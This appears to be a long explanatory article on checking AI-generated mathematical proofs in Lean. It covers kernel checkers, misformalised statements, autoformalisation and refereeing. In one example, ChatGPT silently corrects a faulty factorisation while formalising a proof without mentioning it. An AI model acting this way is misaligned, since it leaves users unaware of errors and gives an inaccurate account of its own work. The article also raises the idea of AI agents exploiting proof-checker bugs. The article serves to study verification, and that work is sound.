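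The website Lean Kernel Arena compares 36 checkers, counting variants of the same program, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In the round under way in late November 2026, the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected every invalid proof, although lean4lean also rejected seven valid ones. The official kernel needed about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, the main library of formalised mathematics, and nanoda needed 16. The fastest checker took 63 seconds. Running several kernels on a new proof therefore takes little computing time. The test suite can only contain kinds of error that someone has already thought of, so a perfect score doesn't rule out an undiscovered bug.

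*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* offers a bet that within a year someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers will examine it, and a flaw will take at least 48 hours to emerge. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, makes a more basic objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He is right that most mathematicians cannot inspect a kernel, but they do not have to trust one expert or company, because anyone can run the check again with a different program.

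### The ten certificates of August 2026

OpenAI published ten results on 1 August with a well-prepared set of Lean files. The model that found the arguments also formalised them. The Italian technology firm noze inspected the release and found no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide` in the ten main files (*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). OpenAI's accompanying data lists only the three standard axioms.

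The word `sorry` does occur elsewhere in the repository, in a folder of challenge files for comparator. It belongs there because a challenge is a statement without its proof. Someone who searched the whole repository for `sorry` could wrongly conclude that the proofs are incomplete.

OpenAI also supplied an index of twelve main results, with the name, file and axioms of each. Readers can compare the formal statements with the original problems by starting from this index instead of the 249-page manuscript. The index gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents did the reviewing.

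Some of the evidence that commentators cited came from OpenAI itself. For example, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported the repository's "sorry" count of zero, a figure listed in a file that OpenAI wrote. To confirm it, an outsider has to compile the proofs and run `#print axioms`.

The version of Lean matters as well. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined the repository as it stood on 2 August, when it specified Lean 4.32.0. That version predates both July fixes. One of them repaired the Collatz bug, which comparator could miss, four days before OpenAI's release. Nothing suggests that any of the ten proofs exploits either bug, but a successful build with Lean 4.32.0 cannot rule this out. Checking the exported proofs with current versions of the official kernel and nanoda would.

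No outsider appears to have published a full rebuild of the ten certificates, although OpenAI included instructions for one. noze describes what the files contain but does not report building them. The human audit aims to examine the evidence for the proofs and does not claim to have reconstructed every line.

*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, has set out for a convincing check of a major result. The statement must match a trusted one, the files must build cleanly, the theorem proved must be confirmed as the intended one, and an independent kernel must accept the proof. The August release makes all of these checks possible, but publishing the files does not mean they have been done.

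Outsiders checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. According to *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative reported that the files compiled, that two tools had matched the theorem with a separate statement depending only on Mathlib, and that several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein built the files separately, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the checker nanoda on 1,484,729 declarations without an error. The paper also reports its own build, which used Lean programs from the official installer and precompiled Mathlib files from the official download service. A fault in either could have affected that build, which is one reason to have separate teams repeat the check with different software.

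## Can a Lean-checked proof be of the wrong statement?

Yes, a proof can pass every check in Lean and still prove a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. Statement fidelity means that the Lean statement has the same meaning as the original mathematical claim. Lean's kernel cannot test this because it receives only the Lean statement, not the original claim in ordinary language. A bad translation is called a misformalisation, and noze describes the result as "a theorem that is true and off target".

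### Four ways to get a statement wrong

Subtraction is a common trap. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another must always give a natural number. Where the ordinary answer would be negative, Lean gives 0, so 0 − 1 is 0. Lean therefore accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem strange : ∃ n : Nat, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

The claim is that some number `n` equals itself minus one. The proof uses 0 for `n`, and `rfl` makes Lean calculate both sides and compare them. In ordinary arithmetic no such number exists, because subtracting `n` from both sides gives 0 = −1. If the author had written `Int`, Lean's type for whole numbers including negative ones, the statement would have been false and impossible to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems for testing AI systems, reports that two of the collections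 contain several statements whose meaning changed in this way. Division can cause a similar problem, because Lean's library defines any number divided by zero as zero.

The audit also found theorems with contradictory hypotheses. For example, the claim that every number below 2 and above 3 equals 100 is true only because no such number exists, so proving it establishes nothing about any number. In research mathematics, the contradiction may be between two of a dozen technical assumptions, where a reader can easily miss it.

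A new definition may also differ from the standard one. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny defined prime numbers without requiring them to be at least 2, and proved that 1 is prime. Two checkers accepted the proof, one of which has a separately written kernel. Comparator would catch this mistake only if the challenge file contained the correct definition.

Finally, an author can leave out a condition. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, his blog about Lean. He writes Fermat's Last Theorem for natural numbers without requiring them to be positive. The resulting statement looks right but can be disproved in one line, because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. This matters for tests such as Epoch AI's collection of Erdős conjectures written in Lean, in which a model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation.

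### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for an Erdős problem that had been open for almost 30 years. The problem starts from a few whole numbers, called bases. Each base $d$ must be at least 3, and the fractions $1/(d-1)$ must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1$. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

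The difficulty depends on whether 1, the zeroth power of every base, may be used. If it may, there is a short proof:

1. List all the powers in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49.
2. Brown's criterion is a known result about such lists. If the list starts with 1, and no term is larger than one plus the sum of all the terms before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list.
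3. For a base $d$, the powers smaller than a number $x$ add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$.
4. Since the fractions $1/(d-1)$ add up to at least 1, the powers of all the bases below $x$ add up to at least $x-1$. Every term therefore meets the criterion.

If the powers must start at $d$ itself, the list no longer starts with 1, so the argument fails. The bases must then also have no common factor, because if they were all even, for example, every sum would be even.

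Harmonic's AI, Aristotle, had solved the easier of two versions of Erdős Problem 124. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Thomas Bloom explained that Erdős had asked the easier version in two problem collections in 1997, whereas the 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked the harder one. The AI proof appeared to give no information about the harder version. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant to ask the harder version in 1997 too and miswritten it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis".

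The Lean translation was not at fault, and a careful comparison of the Lean code with Bloom's website would have found no error. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed that the formal statement matched a slightly stronger form of the question on the website, and Bloom agreed that Erdős had asked the question Aristotle solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. For such problems, checkers have to decide which text, or whose intention, the Lean statement should match.

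### How often statements are wrong

The highest error rate is in miniF2F, a widely used collection of competition problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the collection's formal statements. Most of the problems had also been made easier than the originals.

Experts make fewer mistakes, but still a substantial number. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from that journal by hand and reviewed the translations. Two AI models then searched for mistakes in three rounds and found errors in 11 of the translations (22%). In another seven cases, the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The researchers fixed all the problems before releasing the dataset, and nobody has reported another misformalisation since.

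The dataset's paper also reports that *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, had 3,604 statements by 2 October 2026, and that its maintainers had accepted 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several and others may still contain errors.

These rates apply to statements that may not have been proved. Requiring a proof excludes some errors, because nobody can prove a statement that a mistranslation has made false. But an error that makes a problem easier also makes an AI system more likely to solve it. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 Lean statements, 50 of which (5%) are trivial by accident. If it proves all 50 and 9% of the other 950, 37% of its roughly 136 proofs will be of the wrong statement. The risk is greatest when a model works through a list of ready-made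 Lean statements. It is lower when the model solves the problem in prose first, because readers can then compare the Lean theorem with the one in the paper.

### A short statement and two long ones

The quasi-Riemann theorem, which excludes zeros of the zeta function with real part above 7/8, is one of the easiest results in the October batch to check for a match between the Lean statement and the intended theorem. According to Leech and colleagues, its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition, `riemannZeta`, which leaves "little room for rigging". The GitHub user davegoldblatt has replicated the proof check in a separate repository.

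A definition from Mathlib is more trustworthy than one written for a single paper because other people have already used it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the library has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes adding to Mathlib a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of Dirichlet's theorem that certain arithmetic progressions contain infinitely many primes. That work would probably have exposed mistakes in the underlying definitions. New statements that use these definitions can be very short. In a list of conjectures from the American Institute of Mathematics, the claim that the zeta function has no repeated zeros ends with `deriv riemannZeta z ≠ 0`, which means that the function's derivative is not zero at any of its zeros.

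Readers have to check even a nine-line statement carefully. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value of about −0.98 there. If Mathlib had used 0 instead, the function would have had an artificial zero with real part 1, and the theorem would have been false. Readers also have to check the type of the fraction, because Lean rounds 7/8 down to 0 if it treats 7 and 8 as natural numbers. Finally, they have to compare the scope of the Lean statement with that of the manuscript, which covers every Dirichlet $L$-function as well as the zeta function.

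Statements are much longer in fields where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, is about which features of a geometric shape come from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations. According to Xena, a Lean version that a contributor had proposed for *Formal Conjectures* relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib as of 12 November. In November 2025 Buzzard had pointed out a similar gap for the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which says that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither quantity.

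The company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library of AI-generated code. The definitions cover all 26 sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. He has good reason to think so, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would normally be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The argument fails if a definition is too broad, because a list that accidentally admitted every group would make the theorem trivial.

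### Ways to check a statement

The basic remedy is for someone who knows both Lean and the field to read the statement and every definition it uses, but few people know both. Expert review also misses errors. In the *Annals* project, AI models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements after the researchers had reviewed them all. Using AI models as additional reviewers is cheap, but people still had to judge which of their objections were right.

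Authors can also prove sanity-check lemmas, small theorems that should hold if the definitions are correct. For a definition of primes, they could prove that 2 and 3 are prime and that 1 and 4 are not, which would have exposed Sonny's faulty definition. For the zeta function, they could prove that its value at 2 is $\pi^2/6$. They can also show that a theorem's hypotheses don't contradict each other by constructing an example that satisfies them all. These tests catch gross errors, but a definition can pass them all and still be wrong in a case nobody tested.

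A stronger check is for someone else to formalise the statement without seeing the first version. Lean can then check a proof that the two versions are equivalent. Outsiders did something similar for the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis by matching its theorem with a separate statement. But two people working from the same faulty text may both repeat its error. In the seven *Annals* papers with missing assumptions, a second faithful translation would also have been false. For the Hodge conjecture, an independent version could require writing thousands of lines again.

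Translating the Lean code back into prose lets mathematicians who do not read Lean judge what it proves. Sothanaphan (2026) did this in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* for a formal proof that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle had produced together. But the translator can make mistakes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that someone must still check the new prose against the Lean code, and then against the original argument.

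The same paper shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every input, so no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. The result concerns the worst case, and experts can still agree on what a particular nine-line statement means.

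### The October batch since 10 October

Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the written ones. Six days later, seven specialists in formalisation gave their first impression in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), writing that many of the pairs of written and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

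Buzzard reported on 12 November that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. Its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the full result is unformalised. theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the same is true of the manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates geometric spaces to algebraic structures.

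Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed the Lean code always covered the main theorem, and he suspects the company published before some formalisations were complete. By his figures, the code at least states the main theorem of about 252 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 35%. The first-week figure was 300, or 42%. The two counts may not cover the same files, but the lower one is the safer estimate because it accounts for what the Lean theorems state.

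Not all of the other 252 have been confirmed either. Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet tested the release systematically, although he had no reason to expect the tests to fail. No one appears to have published a complete check since.

OpenAI described the scope of its formal proof more precisely in its next major release, six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture dated 4 December. The conjecture says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to the standard sphere in the stricter sense that calculus requires. OpenAI proved in Lean that the conjecture is false, which requires only one counterexample. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), OpenAI's release note states that the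 formal theorem does not cover this wider claim.

The Lean proof also uses a different mathematical tool from the lead paper to distinguish the new space from the standard sphere, so it confirms the paper's conclusion but not its argument. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small example. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. ChatGPT used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the correction. Lean accepted the result, which confirmed the theorem but left the error in the written proof undetected.

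Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the written paper bounds the derivatives of a solution up to a given order, assuming control of four further derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker than the written lemma. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and the Lean proof of the main theorem does not depend on it. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in another paper cannot rely on the Lean files and has to check the written argument.

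## How does a written proof become a Lean proof, and why do many not?

In autoformalisation, an AI system translates a written proof into Lean. Teams of mathematicians used to spend years formalising a long proof. In October 2026, OpenAI had a Lean version of one major proof a day after its model found the proof. But well over half of the manuscripts the company had posted two weeks earlier came without a complete formalisation.

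### From prose to Lean in six steps

Euclid's theorem, that for any whole number there is a larger prime, has a proof short enough to show the whole process. The written proof takes a number $n$, multiplies all the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, and adds 1. The result has a prime factor. That factor must be larger than $n$, because otherwise it would divide the product and therefore also the added 1.

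1. Fix the statement: for every natural number `n` there is a prime `p` with `n < p`.
2. Split the proof into a graph of lemmas. This theorem depends on two: the product plus one has a prime factor, and any such factor is larger than `n`.
3. Find what Mathlib already has. It contains a general form of the first lemma, for every natural number except 1.
4. Prove the missing lemma.
5. Repair the gaps. The written proof never explains why the product plus one cannot itself be 1, and Mathlib's lemma requires this.
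6. Assemble the parts, then clean up names, repeated arguments and slow proofs.

In the file below, everything is finished except the second lemma, whose proof is still `sorry`.

```lean
import Mathlib

lemma larger_factor (n p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime)
    (hd : p ∣ n.factorial + 1) : n < p := by
  sorry

theorem larger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p := by
  have h : n.factorial + 1 ≠ 1 := by
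    have := n.factorial_pos
    omega
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hd⟩ := Nat.exists_prime_and_dvd h
  exact ⟨p, hp, larger_factor n p hp hd⟩
```

`n.factorial` is the product of the numbers from 1 to `n`, and `∣` means "divides". The lines beginning with `have h` fill the gap by showing that the product is positive, so adding 1 to it cannot give 1. The `obtain` line uses Mathlib's lemma to get a prime factor, and the last line combines that factor with the unfinished lemma. Someone else can replace the `sorry` without understanding the main theorem, which is how large projects divide the work.

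Mathematicians call the graph of lemmas a blueprint. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one for the prime number theorem, which is about how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Kontorovich, who designed the blueprint, recalls software engineers who volunteered a few hours at weekends to prove one goal at a time.

Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem needed a far bigger graph. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalised a complete proof, following a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 or more. An earlier Lean proof by four mathematicians covers the regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so the smaller prime exponents had already been formalised.

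### Which steps still need people

AI systems can now attempt all six steps. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who checks his own papers in Lean, gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). Proving lemmas is the easiest part to automate, because Lean gives immediate feedback on every attempt. A model can also use the error messages to find gaps in the written proof and try to fill them.

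There is no such test for the first step, so a person who knows the subject still has to judge whether the statement and any new definitions are right. People also choose which definitions are worth including in a shared library. Companies sometimes take part in the formalisation itself. OpenAI says its staff helped formalise the proofs of its ten August results, although the model produced the mathematical arguments.

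lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* measures progress on hard theorems, most of which already have published proofs. On an earlier version of the leaderboard the top system, ByteDance's Seed Prover, had solved 45 problems, according to lean-eval. On a later version Axiom Prover led with 264 (lean-eval). The set of problems may have grown in the meantime, so the rise is not a clean measure of improvement. The benchmark also favours problems that one can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions. It therefore says little about how well a system builds the missing ones, which is often the hardest part of formalising new research.

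### From years to days

The best-known formalisation done by humans is that of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales, working with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of it. Hales started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to remove the remaining doubt, and he and his colleagues finished the formal proof in August 2014 using HOL Light and Isabelle, two proof assistants older than Lean.

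| Theorem | Who formalised it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Thomas Hales and 21 colleagues | 2003 to 2014 |
| Feit–Thompson theorem on finite groups | Georges Gonthier and colleagues | 2006 to 2012 |
| Main theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze | Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and others | December 2020 to July 2022 |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture | Terence Tao and about 25 volunteers | About three weeks in late 2023 |
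| Fermat's Last Theorem | An Anthropic model | 11 days in 2026 |
| Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI | One day in October 2026 |

AI accounts for only part of the speed-up. The theorems also differ greatly in length, and later projects could use definitions that earlier teams had to write themselves. The 2023 volunteers needed only three weeks because their proof was short and Mathlib already contained much of what it used.

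AI systems nevertheless improved quickly. In September 2025, Math, Inc. announced that its system Gauss had formalised a strong form of the prime number theorem in three weeks, in about 25,000 lines. The timeline on Lean's website records under January 2026 that AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Anthropic had its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem eight months later.

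The Fermat code has more than 13.4 million lines and takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. Kevin Buzzard writes on Xena that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried it, and that he would not vouch for the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. He reports that he then compiled the code and ran comparator, and the proof passed.

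Buzzard has £1 million over five years to formalise a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He does not know what Anthropic spent but wonders whether it was more. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was true, so he was interested in the method. If an AI system can formalise thousands of pages of published mathematics in 11 days, authors may soon be able to formalise new research as they write it.

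OpenAI's work on the local smoothing conjecture came close to that. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 by constructing a new auxiliary differential equation, and completed the Lean version the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The company contacted outside experts only after that, so they began with a proof that Lean had already accepted. OpenAI later published the Lean files with the written proof, so anyone can compile them and compare the formal statement with Sogge's conjecture.

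The company announced two other results on the same day. It had a Lean proof of the computer science result, but physicists were still reviewing the one in quantum field theory.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, appeared in Lean first. He released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Confidence in the result therefore rested entirely on the Lean files.

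A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared both the statement and the proof correct. The volunteers had worked through the four questions Buzzard set out on his blog the week before.

- Is the statement right? Alpöge proved Mathlib's existing version, which experts in Lean and in number theory had already examined.
- Do the files compile? Dozens of people reported that they did, and that they had reproduced the same exported proof. A full build takes about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 of disk space, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), so most people could not run it on a laptop.
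- Do the files prove that statement? As mentioned earlier, two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched a separate copy of it.
- Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers accepted the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes. 新智元 gives the time as 27 minutes 42 seconds for nanoda and 3 minutes 15 seconds for a new checker called con-leche. Because the export is plain data, a hostile program in Alpöge's source files could not have interfered with these checks.

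The main attraction of con-leche is its formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner wrote con-leche after the kernel bugs of summer 2026, as he explains in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

Such a guarantee rests on a translation of Lean into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each term becomes a member of its type's set. A false statement becomes the empty set. If every step the checker allows respects this translation, the checker cannot accept a proof of a false statement, because that proof would have to be a member of the empty set.

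Breitner's first attempt, which he worked on with Claude from 30 July, produced a separate set-theoretic justification for every step of every proof. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. With con-leche, a single proof about the checker covers all its runs, though users still have to trust the computer that runs the checker. Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

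On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a much shorter version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in an edition meant for reading. The compact edition is less than 1/200 the length of the original and proves the same five theorems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet $L$-functions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it with six kernels in five hours (Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He could not use comparator's sandbox on his computers, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check with the sandbox and got the same result.

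Rubinstein has also used AI systems to draft a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language. Its second version, dated 22 November, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements but does not fully prove any of them, so readers have to rely on the Lean files for those parts of the argument.

### Why most October manuscripts had no complete certificate

OpenAI did not explain why only about 42% of the manuscripts had a formalised main result in the first week. Buzzard suspects that some formalisations were still unfinished, but there may also be mathematical reasons.

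Lean needs definitions of the objects in a proof before anyone can start formalizing it. Whoever adds a definition must also prove its basic properties before it is useful. This can require a lot of code. According to Xena, in the company Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, the file containing the final statement imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Most of the exceptional groups in the classification are still missing from Mathlib.

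A written paper can also cite a published theorem in one sentence, even if the theorem's proof is 200 pages long, but a complete Lean proof has to include a formal version of that proof. The 62-page October manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other manuscripts from the release, one of which concerns the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, a deep question in number theory. A complete Lean proof of the October result would have to include the proofs in both of those manuscripts and the proofs of the older theorems they depend on.

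The amount of background that Mathlib lacks matters more than the length of the paper, since the 199-page zeta-function paper has a Lean proof. Mathematicians compare lengths with the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by that of the written one. Around 2000, Freek Wiedijk found that it was typically about four. For Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the factor is 67 if the literature behind the theorem fills 5,000 pages of 40 lines each.

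Formalisation also takes more tokens when background theory is missing from Lean. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens to find. At ten tokens a line, the finished Fermat code would be 134 million tokens, not counting failed attempts. The 14,831-line formalisation of the unit-distance theorem would be only about 150,000 at the same rate. Formalising a result can therefore take far more tokens than finding it, or far fewer, depending on how much of the earlier theory is already in Lean.

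### Proofs that assume known results

One way to save this work is to assume the published theorems. A result is formalised modulo known results if Lean has checked that it follows from them but has not checked the proofs of those known results. The unit-distance formalisation, for example, assumes two earlier theorems from the literature. Buzzard's project had a similar aim at first, as he promised his funder only that he would reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to mathematics known in the 1980s.

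In Lean, the published theorem can appear as a hypothesis:

```lean
theorem new_result (known : PublishedTheorem) : NewClaim
```

If someone later proves the published theorem in Lean, they can supply that proof for `known` and leave the rest unchanged. Until then, the Lean proof assumes the theorem is true. Checkers must also confirm that `PublishedTheorem` matches the literature, because an author who accidentally writes a stronger version may assume something false, and then the formalisation does not establish `NewClaim`.

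The published version may also be wrong, as it was for the seven *Annals* theorems that were missing an assumption. A human reader would supply it without noticing, but Lean uses the statement exactly as written.

These assumptions are easy to overlook because `#print axioms` does not list hypotheses. The risk that an assumed result is false is small if it is decades old and many mathematicians have used it, but larger if it comes from another unformalised manuscript in the same release.

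Buzzard expects autoformalisation to expose weak points in human papers as well. Some results in his field, number theory, rely on facts "known to the experts" that may not have a complete published proof. An author working in Lean has to state every assumption, including these facts.

### Is machine-written Lean worth keeping?

A complete Lean proof shows that a theorem is correct, provided the Lean statement matches the theorem. Specialists disagree about how useful the code is beyond that.

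Avigad and colleagues, seven formalisation experts, several of whom maintain Mathlib, think that a formalisation has little value if nobody uses it. Their main example is Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. In February 2026 Math, Inc. produced a formal proof while a team of mathematicians was still working on one. The team tried to clean up the AI-generated code, but decided it wasn't worth the effort, discarded the code, and continued with their own version, still with a lot of help from AI. The seven expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value either.

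Mathlib has stricter requirements than the kernel. Its reviewers want definitions general enough for many fields, proofs that others can repair when the library changes, and few duplicate lemmas. An AI system whose only goal is to finish one theorem can ignore these standards, and it may prove the same fact many times in slightly different forms. The short version of the Riemann proof shows how much of a machine-written proof can be unnecessary, and that AI systems can help remove the excess. But shorter code is not always clearer, and the edition meant for reading is four times as long as the compact one.

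Others only need Lean to confirm that a proof is correct. Taylor uses Lean to improve his own research, and for that purpose his code does not need to enter Mathlib. Buzzard, one of the seven critics, also believes that autoformalisation will make refereeing "far less painful". A referee who knows that a proof is correct can concentrate on whether it is interesting and well explained. The code can be ugly, because the only parts of it the referee has to read are the statement and its definitions.

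Much of the disagreement comes from treating old and new theorems alike. Hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem or Viazovska's result, so a Lean proof added little. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean proof was important for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, whose written version is mostly incomprehensible. The October manuscripts are also new, and few people have read them, so Lean proofs of their results would be useful even if unreadable.

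The seven go further, writing that a "lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all". They fear that it would waste millions of dollars, discourage careful work and damage the field for decades. The sphere-packing case supports their concern about waste, but the team carried on, and Buzzard has continued with his own proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Their prediction of longer-term damage concerns funding and careers, and a few months of experience cannot confirm or refute it.

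Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October and took a similar view of libraries. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* recommends that subject experts guide the building of reusable libraries and that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice. It also asks universities to credit people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics.

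Certificates that don't belong in Mathlib could go elsewhere, for example to Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified results that opened for submissions in August 2026. Tao (2026) explains in *Palomar* that the registry is meant to help non-experts in Lean find out whether a set of files proves what its authors say. Jeremy Avigad, one of the seven critics, serves on its scientific advisory board with Tao.

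## How are proofs checked without Lean?

About 467 of the 719 remaining October manuscripts have no Lean theorem that states their main result, based on Kevin Buzzard's November figures. Mathematicians have to check these papers by reading the written proofs. AI systems can help them look for mistakes but miss many.

### What referees check and miss

A referee first works out what a paper claims and how its main lemmas fit together, then tests the steps most likely to fail, for example by trying a lemma on a simple case or looking up a cited theorem to check whether its conditions hold.

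Many referees do much less. The forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026) reviews the evidence in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. The mathematician Nathanson wrote that he thought most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Greiffenhagen interviewed editors of leading journals and found that they first ask for quick opinions on a paper's importance. The check for correctness comes later, takes a long time and does not guarantee that the paper is correct.

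Referees are most likely to miss errors in long technical arguments by people they trust. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, realised only years after publishing an important paper that one of its main lemmas was wrong. According to Fukui, such errors survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hardest arguments in detail. Refereeing worked much better for Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where questions from Nick Katz exposed a gap that Wiles and Richard Taylor took a year to repair. But few results are as important or have such expert readers.

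### The First Proof tests

The best evidence on how experts judge AI-written proofs comes from First Proof, a series of tests that use problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published.

For the first batch, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems on 5 February 2026 and their own solutions nine days later. Publicly available models gave the organisers confidently worded proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026). A proof nearly identical to one of those two already existed.

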